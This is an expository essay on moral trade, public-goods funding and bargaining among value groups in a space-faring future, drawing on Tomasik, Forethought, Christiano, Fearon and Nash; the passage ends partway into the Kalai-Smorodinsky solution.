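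Prude and Lewd could sign a contract to swap what they do, although somebody would have to check what each of them read in private. When only one side objects to what the other does, it can offer resources in exchange for a change. Tomasik proposes this for what he calls suffering subroutines, which are parts of a computer program that are themselves conscious and suffer, and he compares their suffering to pollution. Many factions might want to run learning programs that contain them, and negative utilitarians, who give priority to reducing suffering, would want to prevent this. The negative utilitarians could give the other factions stars and planets that they would otherwise have controlled themselves, if those factions used painless algorithms instead, even ones that take slightly more resources to run. They could spare the stars and planets because they aren't trying to fill the universe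 with anything and need only enough computing power to work out how to reduce suffering.

A painless algorithm that needs only slightly more resources than a painful one is a hybrid good. If it achieves 98 percent as much for the people who run it, it scores 0.98 on their view and close to 1 on the negative utilitarians' view. Opponents of suffering who hold 1 percent of all galaxies could then trade that share for the use of painless algorithms in about half of all galaxies. This trade works even if everyone involved has a linear view.

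Tomasik says the factions would bargain "in a Coase fashion", after the economist Ronald Coase. Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, a polluter and its neighbours will reach an efficient arrangement whichever side the law favours, though the law determines who pays. If the polluter has a right to pollute, the neighbours can pay it to stop, and if they have a right to clean air, it can pay them to put up with the smoke.

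With galaxies, the law could also determine how much suffering there is, because the side that has to compensate the other might run out of resources. In the example above, the opponents of suffering have enough to secure painless algorithms in only half the galaxies. If the law gave them a veto instead, the other factions would have to use painless algorithms everywhere, losing 2 percent of what they value, or offer enough to get the opponents' permission. But a general right to veto whatever one finds abhorrent would also let Annie close Bob's temples, so people would first have to agree on which objections justify a veto.

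Offering someone resources to give up an objectionable practice works best when the practice is only a means to something else. Bob values worship for its own sake. If Annie gave him one of her galaxies to stop worshipping in one of his, he would build temples in the new galaxy, and she would have one fewer for herself. To make a deal worthwhile, she would have to offer something he values about as much as worship, and some people would refuse any such offer on principle.

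Sometimes an objector can get part of what they want through compromise. In another of Tomasik's scenarios, a robotics company trains its robots with an extremely effective algorithm that makes them suffer. Robot welfarists ask for a ban, but the two sides agree that the company may use the algorithm only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need. The company keeps the few uses it would find hardest to replace, and the robots suffer much less. This deal works only if the company needs the algorithm much more for some jobs than for others. If every use were equally valuable, the company would lose value in proportion to the share of uses the committee refused.

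### Would linear views end up with most of the resources?

Linear views are hard to combine, which would matter little if few people held them. But *Moral public goods are a big deal* calls it plausible that linear preferences will direct most spending once people are extremely wealthy.

They expect people's other wants to run out quickly. In a simplified version of their formula, a person's satisfaction is

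√*x* + 0.025*y*,

where *x* is what she spends on ordinary wants such as food and shelter, and *y* is what she spends on something she values linearly, such as simulated copies of herself. Each extra dollar spent on ordinary wants adds less than the one before, and beyond $400 it adds less than a dollar spent on copies. With $10,000 she spends 4 percent on ordinary wants, and with $1 million she spends 0.04 percent. Even someone who cares only slightly about a linear want will eventually spend nearly everything on it.

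This argument fails if people divide their spending in fixed proportions, and Forethought acknowledges that people mostly seem to do this today. People who learn that some charities do enormous amounts of good per dollar very rarely move money from their own projects to those charities. One explanation is that each person acts like a compromise between a selfish part and an unselfish part, each with a fixed share of the budget. Such a person might spend 10 percent on linear wants however rich she became.

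Trade could also move resources towards linear views. Because people with satiable views prefer safe galaxies to risky claims, Forethought expects them to trade away most of their resources to people with linear preferences. This seems likely if they care very little about anything beyond their first galaxy or so, because they would then give up many risky claims for one safe galaxy. If they would give up only three risky claims for each safe galaxy, people with linear views could buy at most three times as many claims as they had safe galaxies.

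People might also adopt linear views because they find the arguments for them convincing. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives two such arguments in its notes. One starts from the idea that the value of doing good here shouldn't depend on how much good there is elsewhere. If each additional happy person counted for less than the one before, we couldn't say how good it is to create a happy person here without knowing how many live in galaxies we can't see. The economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson studied this condition, which they call separability. Given some standard technical axioms, the only views that satisfy it across space and time are those that are linear in the number of people at a given level of wellbeing.

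The other argument is that even people who reject separability may end up acting as if they had linear views. Suppose the value of the whole universe is the square root of the amount of good in it. If nothing good existed elsewhere, creating two units of good would be only 1.41 times as valuable as creating one. But if distant civilisations had already created a million units, creating two more would be almost exactly twice as valuable as creating one more.

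Someone who cares only about the difference our own civilisation makes can accept all of this and still have a satiable view. Many people with common-sense views may think this way, or may not have worked out their views at all. MacAskill thinks most people today probably don't rank possible futures consistently enough for their values to be put on a numerical scale. He and Moorhouse think it plausible that advice from superintelligent AI would lead many more of them to linear views. But people might also reject separability once they saw that it led them to gamble a guaranteed utopia on a tiny chance of something much larger.

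People can want more without limit for non-moral reasons. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone could consistently value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more shrines to their own image, knowing that the shrines benefit nobody else. If people with great wealth end up pursuing whichever of their wants fades most slowly, some will pursue wants like these.

Billionaires' spending gives a rough idea of what people do once their ordinary wants are satisfied. MacAskill puts their total wealth at around $16 trillion and assumes a real return of 5 percent, which gives them an income of $800 billion a year. He estimates they give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, or around 6 percent of that income. He takes this as weak evidence that even vastly greater wealth won't significantly raise the fraction of spending that goes to altruistic causes.

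The estimate of billionaires' giving is indirect. People with over $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022, billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, and MacAskill assumes that they give in proportion to their wealth. He also notes that billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, so giving may be 20 to 50 percent of what they spend. The 6 percent figure therefore doesn't establish that they prefer luxuries to charity. Some may be saving money to give away later, while others may simply want a larger fortune, a desire that might never be satisfied.

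### How much would the correct view control?

If the correct moral view is linear, what matters is how much its supporters hold compared with everyone else who has linear preferences. Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought roughly guess that if 1 in *N* people have altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, altruists will make up about 10 in *N* of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind. For example, if 1 person in 1,000 is altruistic, about 1 in 100 of the people with linear preferences will be.

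On this guess, altruists are ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess this because they think few people today have values on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. They don't expect a larger factor, because reflection and wealth could give many other people linear preferences too. They give no calculation for the factor of 10. If every altruist has a linear view, their guess implies that about one person in ten has linear preferences of some kind.

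This changes the result of the Milky Way deal, in which a minority with 1 percent of all wealth could buy nearly all the distant galaxies because nobody else wanted them much. Suppose that altruists are 1 percent of the population, that another 9 percent want the same galaxies for copies of themselves or for shrines, and that everyone is equally wealthy. The altruists can outbid the satiable majority, but not the other people with linear preferences, so they end up with about a tenth of the distant galaxies. To get half, they would need to be as numerous as those rivals, at 9 percent of the population.

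Even that assumes all the altruists hold the correct view. If the 1 percent were split evenly among ten linear views that had no good hybrids, the supporters of the correct view would get about a hundredth of the distant galaxies. A hybrid with the self-interested groups could raise that share. People who want blissful copies of themselves, for instance, already want something a hedonist would value. The gain would depend on how much bliss a human-like mind can get from its resources, compared with the most efficient mind anyone could build.

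## Can people who mostly want private goods pay for shared ones?

Altruists may get only a tenth of the distant galaxies if they bid against people who want those galaxies for copies of themselves. But those people might also care a little about whatever the altruists care about most. If enough of them do, they could all gain by agreeing to pay for it together.

Suppose a million people each own one distant galaxy. Each owner could fill it with copies of themselves, a private good that no one else values, or with a shared good that all of them value, such as societies of happy, flourishing people. Everyone has linear preferences for both goods and values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. Acting alone, each owner would make copies. But if they all made the shared good instead, each would get a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth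 as much, which is worth 1,000 times as much to them as their one galaxy of copies.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* begins with this case. A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that he was writing the paper with his colleague Tom Davidson, who had the original idea, and Mia Taylor, who led the analysis of whether people could coordinate to pay.

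A score of 1,000 is still only a thousandth of what each person would get by owning all the galaxies and filling them with copies of themselves. A moral group that cares only about the shared good would gain far more from the deal. Even if it owned almost nothing, every galaxy would be used for that good, which the group would consider a near-best future. The deal also doesn't require a hybrid good that suits a million different tastes, because these people already have one taste in common.

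### An old argument about charity

Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Friedman wrote that poverty distressed him and that he benefited from its relief equally whether he or someone else paid. People might therefore all be willing to contribute, but only if they were assured that everyone else would. Public pressure can provide that assurance in a small community, but Friedman thought this was much harder in large, impersonal societies. Hochman and Rodgers developed the point in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (1969), whose title refers to transfers that leave nobody worse off, including those who pay.

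The name came later, from Christiano's blog post *Moral public goods* (2020), about a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, and cares about himself as much as about all the peasants together. Welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so a dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble. But the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so giving away a dollar is worth a hundredth as much to him as keeping it. A tax of a dollar on every noble, however, sends $1,000 to the peasants, which he values ten times as much as the dollar he loses.

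Christiano says the nobles prefer a 90 percent income tax, with the proceeds shared equally, to no tax. On these numbers, they roughly break even at 90 percent, and a formula in the comments on *Moral public goods* also gives 90 percent as the highest tax they would support. They do best at about 45 percent, which makes their total income equal to the peasants'.

Nobles with widely differing levels of concern for the peasants would want the tax but not give alone, although one commenter objected that this combination could be rare. A noble would give unprompted only if he cared about the peasants a hundred times as much as he does now, and he would still gain from a small tax if he cared only a fifth as much as he does now. In general, if n people pay a tax, the most generous person who won't give alone cares roughly n times as much about the recipients as the least generous person who supports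 the tax.

Another commenter doubted that people value the end of extreme poverty for its own sake, because if they did, governments would work harder to coordinate their aid. Donors may mainly want to see themselves as good people. Forethought would count that satisfaction as a private good, because only those who give enjoy it. If the desire for this satisfaction explains most charity today, charity is poor evidence that people share even a faint moral preference that a tax could draw on.

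### Ten billion people and 100 trillion dollars

Forethought's larger model adds a third term to the formula for ordinary wants and copies of oneself. Each person's satisfaction is now

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

where *x* is what she spends on basic goods, *y* is what she spends on private goods such as copies, and *g* is what everyone together spends on the shared good. There is $100 trillion to spend, and a dollar buys one unit of anything. The results depend on who decides:

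| Who decides | Basic goods | Private goods | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Anyone acting alone spends $400 on basic goods and the rest on copies, as in the simpler version of the formula, because a dollar spent on the shared good adds only 5 × 10⁻¹². One ruler therefore spends $400 on basic goods, while 10 billion people with $10,000 each spend $4 trillion on them in total.

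If they all agree to match each other's contributions, each dollar a person puts in buys $10 billion of the shared good. That adds 0.05 to her satisfaction, twice as much as a dollar of copies, so she buys no copies. She spends $100 on basic goods, the point where another dollar of them would also add 0.05, and puts the rest into the shared good. Her satisfaction rises from 260 to 505.

People who mostly want private goods can agree to pay for a shared one if enough of them join. Each person values a dollar spent on copies 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good, so an agreement to fund the shared good benefits them only if more than 5 billion take part. Four billion people would spend nothing on it, however well they coordinated. The same is true if 10 billion people hold the wealth but only 4 billion care about the shared good.

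Well above the threshold, how much people care about the shared good hardly affects how much they spend on it. If everyone in the model cared ten times as much, spending on it would rise only from 99 to 99.99 percent of the total. Forethought concludes that we should perhaps worry less about how selfish people are and more about whether enough of them share a worthwhile goal.

Forethought also argues from the model for spreading power widely, as long as the people who hold it can coordinate. The number of people needed depends on how strongly they prefer private goods to the shared one. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that people value private goods a few thousand or a few million times as much, and somewhat plausible that the ratio is a few billion. Thousands of powerful people might be enough at the lower ratios, but at the highest, even the world's present population might be too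 small.

### When one ruler would pay more

These results assume linear preferences for both copies and the shared good. Forethought also tried other preferences and found that coordination never reduced spending on the shared good, though spreading power sometimes did.

In this invented example, a society has 1,000 units of wealth, held either by one ruler or equally by 100 people. In the table, *x* is what one person spends on private wants, and *g* is total spending on the shared good.

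| Preferences | Shared spending: one ruler | 100 people acting alone | 100 people acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: *x* + 0.02*g* | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Diminishing returns: √*x* + 0.1√*g* | 1% | 0.01% | 50% |
| Private wants that end at 1 unit, with 0.005*g* for the shared good | 99.9% | 90% | 90% |
| A fixed tenth of the budget for the shared good | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With diminishing returns, the ruler gives more to the shared good than 100 uncoordinated people do together. He has more to spend on himself, so his private wants become less urgent, while each of the 100 still has pressing ones. But if the 100 coordinate, they give more than the ruler. Each unit a person gives then brings in 100, so they spend half of everything on the shared good.

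In the third row, the ruler spends the most on the shared good. His private wants run out after 1 unit, so he spends the other 999 on the shared good, while a hundred people need 100 units between them for their private wants. Coordination doesn't help, because each unit given brings in shared goods worth only 0.5 (100 × 0.005), which is less than the private benefit it replaces. The ruler spends more only because he has fewer people to satisfy, and the difference becomes trivial once everyone is very rich. With 1,000,000 units of wealth instead of 1,000, the 100 people would spend 99.99 percent on the shared good.

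Coordination makes no difference to people who give a fixed share. Forethought notes that if such a person acts as if her selfish and moral parts had struck a bargain, the moral part cares about how much she gives, not how much of the shared good exists. Strictly speaking, she isn't paying for a public good. If the moral part has linear preferences and the selfish part's wants fade, she gives a growing share to the shared good as she gets richer.

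The comparison with a ruler also assumes that the ruler wants the same things as everyone else. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects people who win total power to be worse than a random member of the public, and gave Stalin, Hitler and Mao as examples. A sadist who owned every galaxy and had satisfied all his private wants still wouldn't use what was left to help anyone. When many people share power, one person's bad values matter less, though the group still has to find a way to make its members contribute to shared goods.

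### Why people would rather stay out

If all million owners switch, each scores 1,000. An owner who kept making copies while the other 999,999 switched would score 1,000.999, with 1 point from the copies and 999.999 from the shared good. Economists call this free-riding, and every owner has the same incentive to do it. If they all do, each goes back to scoring 1.

People can sometimes prevent free-riding by charging for access. Harbours, for example, may once have funded lighthouses through fees on the ships that docked there. But when people value the existence of happy people in a galaxy they will never visit, there is no access to charge them for. Social pressure might help within communities of hundreds or thousands, but that is too few people if the deal needs millions. Social norms are also hard to renegotiate when the expected contribution is wrong or the punishment is too harsh.

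*Distributed public goods provision* (Christiano 2020) proposes a norm that each person give 100 times what they would gain if the good got 1 percent more funding. Contributions under this norm add up to the good's budget only when another dollar would bring exactly a dollar of benefit across everyone, which is the efficient level. Newcomers who ignore the norm can't make the original community worse off, but they can still enjoy what it pays for. The norm therefore depends on people being generous when they would do better by keeping their money.

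Forethought at first hoped that superintelligent AI would solve the problem by making contracts easy to make and promises credible. The obvious tool is an assurance contract, which commits each person to pay only if enough others sign. If it requires everyone to sign, nobody can free-ride, because a single refusal cancels the deal. But the deal also fails if one person refuses by mistake or because the organiser misjudged what they want. If each of a million people had a 1-in-100,000 chance of refusing, they would all sign only about once in 22,000 attempts.

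Lowering the requirement to 90 percent allows a few refusals but brings back the temptation to stay out. Forethought models a single vote in which *N* people decide at the same time whether to sign. If at least 90 percent sign, each signer pays $1, and 0.9*N* dollars go to the shared good. Otherwise nobody pays. Each person values a dollar spent on the shared good as much as *m* dollars of private goods.

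Signing helps only if the contract would otherwise fall exactly one signature short. In that case the signer gains 0.9*mN* − 1. If the contract would have passed anyway, signing costs $1 and achieves nothing. People are indifferent between signing and staying out when

P(exactly one short) × (0.9*mN* − 1) = P(enough others sign).

If everyone signs, each person could safely drop out, so that outcome can't be stable. Nobody signing is stable, because one signature alone does nothing. Forethought looks for a middle case in which everyone signs with the same probability, chosen so that the equation holds.

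If 1,000 people value the shared good at 1 percent of private goods, each signs with a probability of about 89.5 percent, and the contract passes about 33 percent of the time. (Forethought's formula uses 899 other people instead of 999, but the 33 percent is right for 999.) If 100 million people value it at 0.1 percent, the contract passes 99 percent of the time. If they value it at 0.001 percent, the contract almost never passes, even though it would give each person $900 of value for $1. Forethought puts the chance of passing in that case at 0.001 percent, but its equation gives about 0.1 percent.

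The deal fails because one signature in 100 million is very unlikely to be decisive. The chance that the contract is exactly one short is at most about 1 in 7,500, so a benefit of $900 doesn't justify the risk of paying unnecessarily, but a benefit of $90,000 does. Larger groups have an advantage if *m* stays the same, because with 100 times as many people, each is about a tenth as likely to be decisive, but the deal is worth 100 times as much.

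The same equation implies that the million galaxy owners would succeed about 80 percent of the time, which is better than one might expect from Forethought's general pessimism about contracts. The 10 billion people in the larger model would almost never succeed, because working together only doubles the value of their money.

The assumption that everyone signs with the same probability matters too. If exactly 900 of 1,000 people signed, none of them would want to withdraw, since each would know the contract would fail without them. But someone would have to decide which 100 people could stay out. If the organiser drew 900 names by lot and asked only those people, the contract would again fail unless all of them signed.

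Other designs don't get much further. A dominant assurance contract pays signers a small sum if the deal fails, but people may still refuse to sign in the hope that it will succeed without them. Quadratic funding attracts donors by matching what they give, so it needs an outside source of money. Forethought cites a proof by Saijo and Yamato (2010) that, among certain schemes with a single round, no voluntary one can guarantee that everyone will contribute to a public good from which nobody can be excluded. Forethought has spent less time on schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who has paid so far, and thinks one of these might work.

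### Removing the wish to pay

Perfectly rational people with known preferences could avoid some of these problems. An organiser would know who stood to gain, offer a unanimous contract to those people alone, and count on them all to sign. But someone who expects this, and has the technology to change her own values, can remove her concern for the shared good. She would then refuse any contract, so the organiser would leave her out. This serves her original values, since she keeps her galaxy for copies while others provide the good she used to want. Everyone else has the same reason to do this, and if they all do, nobody will contribute to the shared good.

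The organiser could respond by promising in advance to include in the deal everyone who had ever cared about the shared good. A person who had changed her values would then wreck the deal by refusing to sign, which her original self wouldn't want. The plan requires a reliable record of what people used to value. The organiser also has to make the promise before people change themselves, so each side has a reason to act before the other. Forethought suspects this problem may have no solution.

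### Making everyone pay

A tax avoids both problems. Nobody can keep their money by refusing to sign, and someone who stops caring about the shared good still owes the same amount. All million galaxy owners would vote for a law requiring them all to switch, because it would raise each owner's score from 1 to 1,000. For this reason, Forethought currently thinks taxation is the best way to pay for moral public goods, and that a society that has spread into space should keep one government, or a few, with the power to tax.

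When there are many independent governments, each has a reason to let the others pay for shared goods. Christiano imagines rich countries whose citizens care equally about themselves, their country and the world. Acting separately, such countries might send abroad only 10 percent of what they redistribute, though everyone would prefer a treaty that committed them all to 50 percent. A future with millions of self-governing star systems would have the same problem, even if each system taxed its own residents perfectly.

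David Friedman argued in *The Machinery of Freedom* that if nearly everyone wants to feed the hungry, a kind person will do it without the state. Christiano replied that public funding works partly because it is compulsory. People who won't give alone may still vote for a tax because it makes everyone else pay too.

But a tax also falls on people who don't want what it funds. Suppose 60 percent of the million owners care a little about one shared good and 40 percent care as much about another. If the majority taxes everyone and spends all the revenue on its own good, each of its members scores 1,000, and each member of the minority falls from 1 to 0. The law could instead make everyone pay but let each person choose which of the two goods to fund. Majority members would then score 600 and minority members 400, still far more than 1. The majority has no selfish reason to allow this, and someone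 who wanted neither good would lose their galaxy under either law.

The political philosopher Alan Patten gives a fairness argument for accepting some of this cost. If the state leaves public goods to voluntary schemes, people whose idea of a good life depends on collective action are at a disadvantage compared with people who can pursue theirs alone. He argues that the state sometimes has good reason to use general taxation to fund goods that not everyone values. That supports some taxation for shared goods, but hardly a rule that devotes everything to one group's good. In Forethought's larger model, the tax would take 99 percent of all wealth, so anyone who didn't share the majority's goal would lose almost everything.

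### What would the money buy?

People whose values fully converged would pay for the same things without a deal, and people with nothing in common would have nothing to pool money for. If their values partly overlap, they might share several goals, and the one with the widest appeal isn't always the one they fund.

Forethought gives the example of a nationalist in a world of 10 billion people, a billion of whom belong to his movement. He values a unit of resources at 1 if it goes to copies of himself, 0.01 if it benefits his nation, and 0.0001 if it goes to a universal good that everyone shares. If he and his fellow nationalists each give one unit to the nation, the gifts are worth a billion times 0.01 to him, or 10 million. If everyone in the world gives one unit to the universal good, the gifts are worth 10 billion times 0.0001 to him, or only 1 million. He will therefore join the nationalists,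 even though ten times as many people want the universal good. He would choose the universal good only if he valued a unit spent on it more than a tenth as much as a unit spent on his nation.

Even the good with the widest appeal might not be the best use of resources. Humans may especially value the wellbeing of minds like their own, and pay for societies of happy humans when other minds could get far more joy or freedom from the same matter and energy. People could also pool their money to punish wrongdoers excessively, which Forethought considers worse than spending it on themselves, or to leave vast regions of space as nature reserves, which it considers worthless. (A shared value might also give outsiders an easier target for threats.)

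Forethought expects such cases to matter less than the gains, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. It also says that if there is an objectively best use of resources, many people might give it a little weight, which is enough for pooling to work. But the nationalist would also give it a little weight and still spend his money on something else.

### Cooperating with people who are out of reach

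Forethought's last proposal, evidential cooperation, needs neither a contract nor a government. It relies on evidential decision theory, under which people should choose the action they would be most pleased to learn they had taken, considering both what the choice causes and what it is evidence for. The universe may be large enough to contain enormous numbers of beings who reason much as we do, far beyond any region we could affect. If one person chooses to pay for a shared good, that is evidence that many of these beings will make the same choice. Evidential cooperation means taking their choices into account. Caspar Oesterheld set out the idea in *Multiverse-wide cooperation via coordinated decision-making*.

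Suppose a billion such reasoners each value copies of themselves a thousand times as much as the shared good, and a thousand of them are so alike that they also value one another's copies. If one of that thousand makes copies, she learns that the rest of the billion probably will too, but she cares about the copies made by only a thousand of them. If she pays for the shared good instead, the others probably will too, and she values what all billion produce. Paying for the shared good is therefore accompanied by a million times as much spending that she cares about, which more than makes up for valuing the good a thousand times less. Forethought thinks the true multiplier, a million in this example, could exceed 10³⁰, and that even a 1 percent correlation between people's choices could matter a great deal with so many people.

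Free-riding disappears because someone who decides to keep her money should expect similar reasoners to keep theirs. This would apply even to a dictator who owned every galaxy within reach, so spreading power on Earth would matter much less for funding the shared good.

The argument works only if people accept evidential decision theory or something close to it. Under causal decision theory, which counts only an action's effects, the dictator's choice does nothing for anyone in a distant universe, so he should make copies. He also has to care about shared goods in places he can never go. Someone who cares only about the difference our own civilisation makes would get nothing from the other contributions.

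People's choices also have to be similar enough to count as evidence about one another, and researchers at Forethought disagree about how often people who reason alike also want the same private things. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, from CLR, a research group that works on reducing suffering, notes that potential partners differ in their resources, their knowledge and how common their values are. It argues that cooperation could still work if people chose their rules for it carefully enough, but that they could easily get this wrong. Supporters of a popular view might adopt the rule "do whatever benefits the most value systems" because it favours them, and expect everyone else to adopt it too. But people with rare values have no reason to think that way, so the popular group's choice would be weak evidence of what they will do, and the group might not get the gains it expected.

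MacAskill also worries about which values these distant civilisations would share. Almost any society needs knowledge, survival and growth, and may come to value them for their own sake. If happiness is what matters, a huge cooperative effort to produce more knowledge would be a terrible waste. He told 80,000 Hours that the proposal makes him more optimistic, but that he wouldn't put much weight on a prediction that people will adopt a particular decision theory, hold particular beliefs about the cosmos and then follow an argument he and his friends had recently come up with.

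## Why would rivals settle, and on what division?

Most of the groups described so far already own their galaxies when they start to bargain. If nobody has a secure claim yet, a group could try to take everything. Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists are in this position, racing to control the first artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual work a human can). The winner will impose its values on every galaxy within reach. If complete victory scores 100 and defeat scores 0, the compromise described earlier gives each side about 60 for certain, while an even contest gives each an average of 50.

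Tomasik uses a simple formula for the best available compromises. If the welfarists score *W*, the ecologists can score at most

*E* = 100 − *W*²/100.

A side loses little by making its first concessions. Raising the welfarists' score from 0 to 10 lowers the ecologists' score by 1 point, while raising it from 90 to 100 lowers the ecologists' score by 19. On a graph, these compromises form a curve that bulges outwards. In a contest, each side's expected score is 100 times its chance of winning, so the expected results lie on the straight line between the two complete victories. When the welfarists score 50, the ecologists score 50 on the line and 75 on the curve. Both sides can gain from a deal wherever the curve is above the line, which Tomasik expects unless their values are exact opposites.

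### Settlement as insurance

A satiable group has even more reason to settle, because fighting would risk leaving it with nothing for a chance at far more than it could use. Tomasik gives the example of an egoist who wants only one immortal copy of herself, perhaps with a few backups. If a billion equally powerful people fought for the universe, she would have a one-in-a-billion chance of getting her copy, along with billions of galaxies she had no use for. A settlement could give all billion people their copies using very little of the universe.

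Tomasik compares this to insurance, which people buy because they dislike risk and insurers sell because a single claim hardly matters to them. Similarly, a group with a linear view should be happy to guarantee the egoist her copy in exchange for her small chance of winning everything. Egoists could also bargain together, as people do in a group insurance plan, to save the effort of negotiating one by one.

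An agent with increasing returns would turn down this insurance. Tomasik imagines one that values a happy brain by the square of its size. If a brain made from all the matter in reach is worth 1, a brain made from half of it is worth only a quarter. An even chance of getting everything is worth a half, so the agent would rather gamble than accept half the matter. It would accept only a guaranteed share of at least 71 percent, and two evenly matched agents of this kind couldn't both get that much. They could still toss a coin for everything and avoid the losses of a fight. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

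### A deal that both sides prefer to fighting

Fighting harms both sides, so rivals have a reason to settle even when their aims are exactly opposed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) shows this with two states that dispute some territory. State A would win a war with probability *p*, and the winner would take all the territory. War would also cause A losses worth a fraction *a* of the territory, and B losses worth a fraction *b*. If both states are risk-neutral, war is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* is therefore better for both than war. Fearon calls this range of shares the bargaining range.

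In one example, two people can share $100 if they agree on a split. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting gives each of them $30 on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. If they dislike risk, the range of splits they both prefer to fighting is wider, and it exists even if fighting is free.

Two linear groups that each consider the other's projects worthless have no such dislike of risk. If one has a 90 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy nothing, neither group gains by dividing the galaxies 90 to 10 instead. But if the war would destroy a tenth of the galaxies, the stronger group could expect only 81 percent of them and the weaker group 9 percent. Both would then prefer any settlement that gave the weaker group between 9 and 19 percent.

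Fearon measures the losses from war relative to what the winner gets. A war that would be ruinous by today's standards might destroy very little compared with 20 billion galaxies, so the bargaining range for linear groups could be very narrow. But a contest that might cause extinction would carry a large expected loss on any scale.

### Why they might fight anyway

Disagreement about the odds can keep two sides from reaching a deal that would benefit both. If each person in the $100 example is sure of winning, each thinks fighting is worth $80, and no split can give them both that much. Fearon argues that fully rational people with the same information wouldn't disagree like this, but each side usually knows things the other doesn't. Before their war in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had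 better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Telling the Russians this wouldn't have helped, because they would have had no reason to believe it.

A side can also hide how much it would mind a fight. Suppose that, in the $100 example, one player makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Fighting would cost her $20, and it is equally likely to cost her opponent $5 or $35. An opponent with the lower cost will refuse anything under $45, while one with the higher cost will accept $15. If she offers $45, she keeps $55 for certain. If she offers $15, she has an even chance of keeping $85 or fighting, which is worth $30 to her, so she gets $57.50 on average. The low offer is better for her, even though half the time it leads to a fight that both players would have paid to avoid.

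Asking an opponent how badly war would hurt it wouldn't help, because one that would be badly hurt would also claim otherwise. In July 1914, Germany's foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russian warnings then had little effect on German leaders. A government can make its warnings more believable by mobilising troops, which it would be less likely to do if it were bluffing. But mobilising can itself make war more likely.

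Moral groups could lie about their values too. A majority that barely cares about distant galaxies might pretend to value them so that it can demand more in exchange for them. A group that needs only 0.1 percent of the universe has less reason to exaggerate, because it gains nothing from a larger share.

Tomasik wonders why animals don't settle more often. Two evenly matched bull seals could divide a harem of 100 cows equally and avoid injury, but they fight. He is unsure of the reason but suggests that animals may find it harder to judge their odds accurately than to fight and see who wins.

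Some disputes also seem to allow only one winner. Two religions might each want sole possession of the same holy planet, for example. Fearon discusses the quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian war. He doubts that many disputes are impossible to divide by nature. The sides can usually pay each other, bring in other issues, take turns or draw lots, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Two kings could in principle have ruled Spain in alternate years, but this would have broken too many conventions for people to accept it. The two religions could likewise draw lots for the planet and give the loser some other galaxies, if their members could accept such an arrangement and the loser kept to it. (Fearon's other main explanation for war is that a side may be unable to promise convincingly that it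 will keep a deal, especially if it is growing stronger.)

### The Nash solution

Even when both sides know that they can gain from a deal, they still have to choose one. The mathematician Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed that they choose the deal with the largest product of gains. If the two sides score *x*₁ and *x*₂ with the deal, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ at the disagreement point, they should maximise

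(*x*₁ − *d*₁) × (*x*₂ − *d*₂).

In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack own various small items and have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units by his own measure and Jack gains 5 by his, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, for a product of 56. If Bill added a box to the original deal, he would gain 8 and Jack 6, for a product of 48.

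This rule suits moral groups because it doesn't require a common unit of value. If Bill multiplied all his scores by ten, every product would be ten times as large, and the same deal would still have the highest product. If they added their gains instead, Bill could get the deal he prefers just by using bigger numbers.

Nash derived the rule from four requirements. The sides shouldn't choose a deal if another would be better for both. Changing the units in which one side measures value shouldn't change the deal. If the two sides are in the same position, they should gain equally, which Nash describes as equal bargaining skill. Finally, removing options the sides didn't choose shouldn't change which deal they choose, a requirement economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

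To show that these requirements lead to his rule, Nash rescales both sides' scores so that the deal with the largest product gives each a gain of 1. No available deal then gives gains totaling more than 2. If one did, the sides could take a lottery with a small chance of that deal and the original deal otherwise, and their expected gains would have a product greater than 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which no total exceeds 2. In that larger set, the sides should choose the deal that gives each a gain of 1, because it treats them equally and no other deal is better for both. That deal is also in the original set, so by the fourth requirement they should choose it there too.

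In an even contest, Nash's rule gives Tomasik's welfarists about 61 points and the ecologists about 63. If the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning, the expected scores without a deal (the disagreement point) are 20 for the welfarists and 80 for the ecologists. Nash's rule then gives them 33.3 and 88.9, which Tomasik's table approximates as 34 and 88. The welfarists gain more points from the deal than the ecologists do, but they still end up with far fewer.

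### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule. The sides choose the best deal that gives each the same fraction of its maximum gain, which is the most it could gain if the other got no less than its disagreement score.

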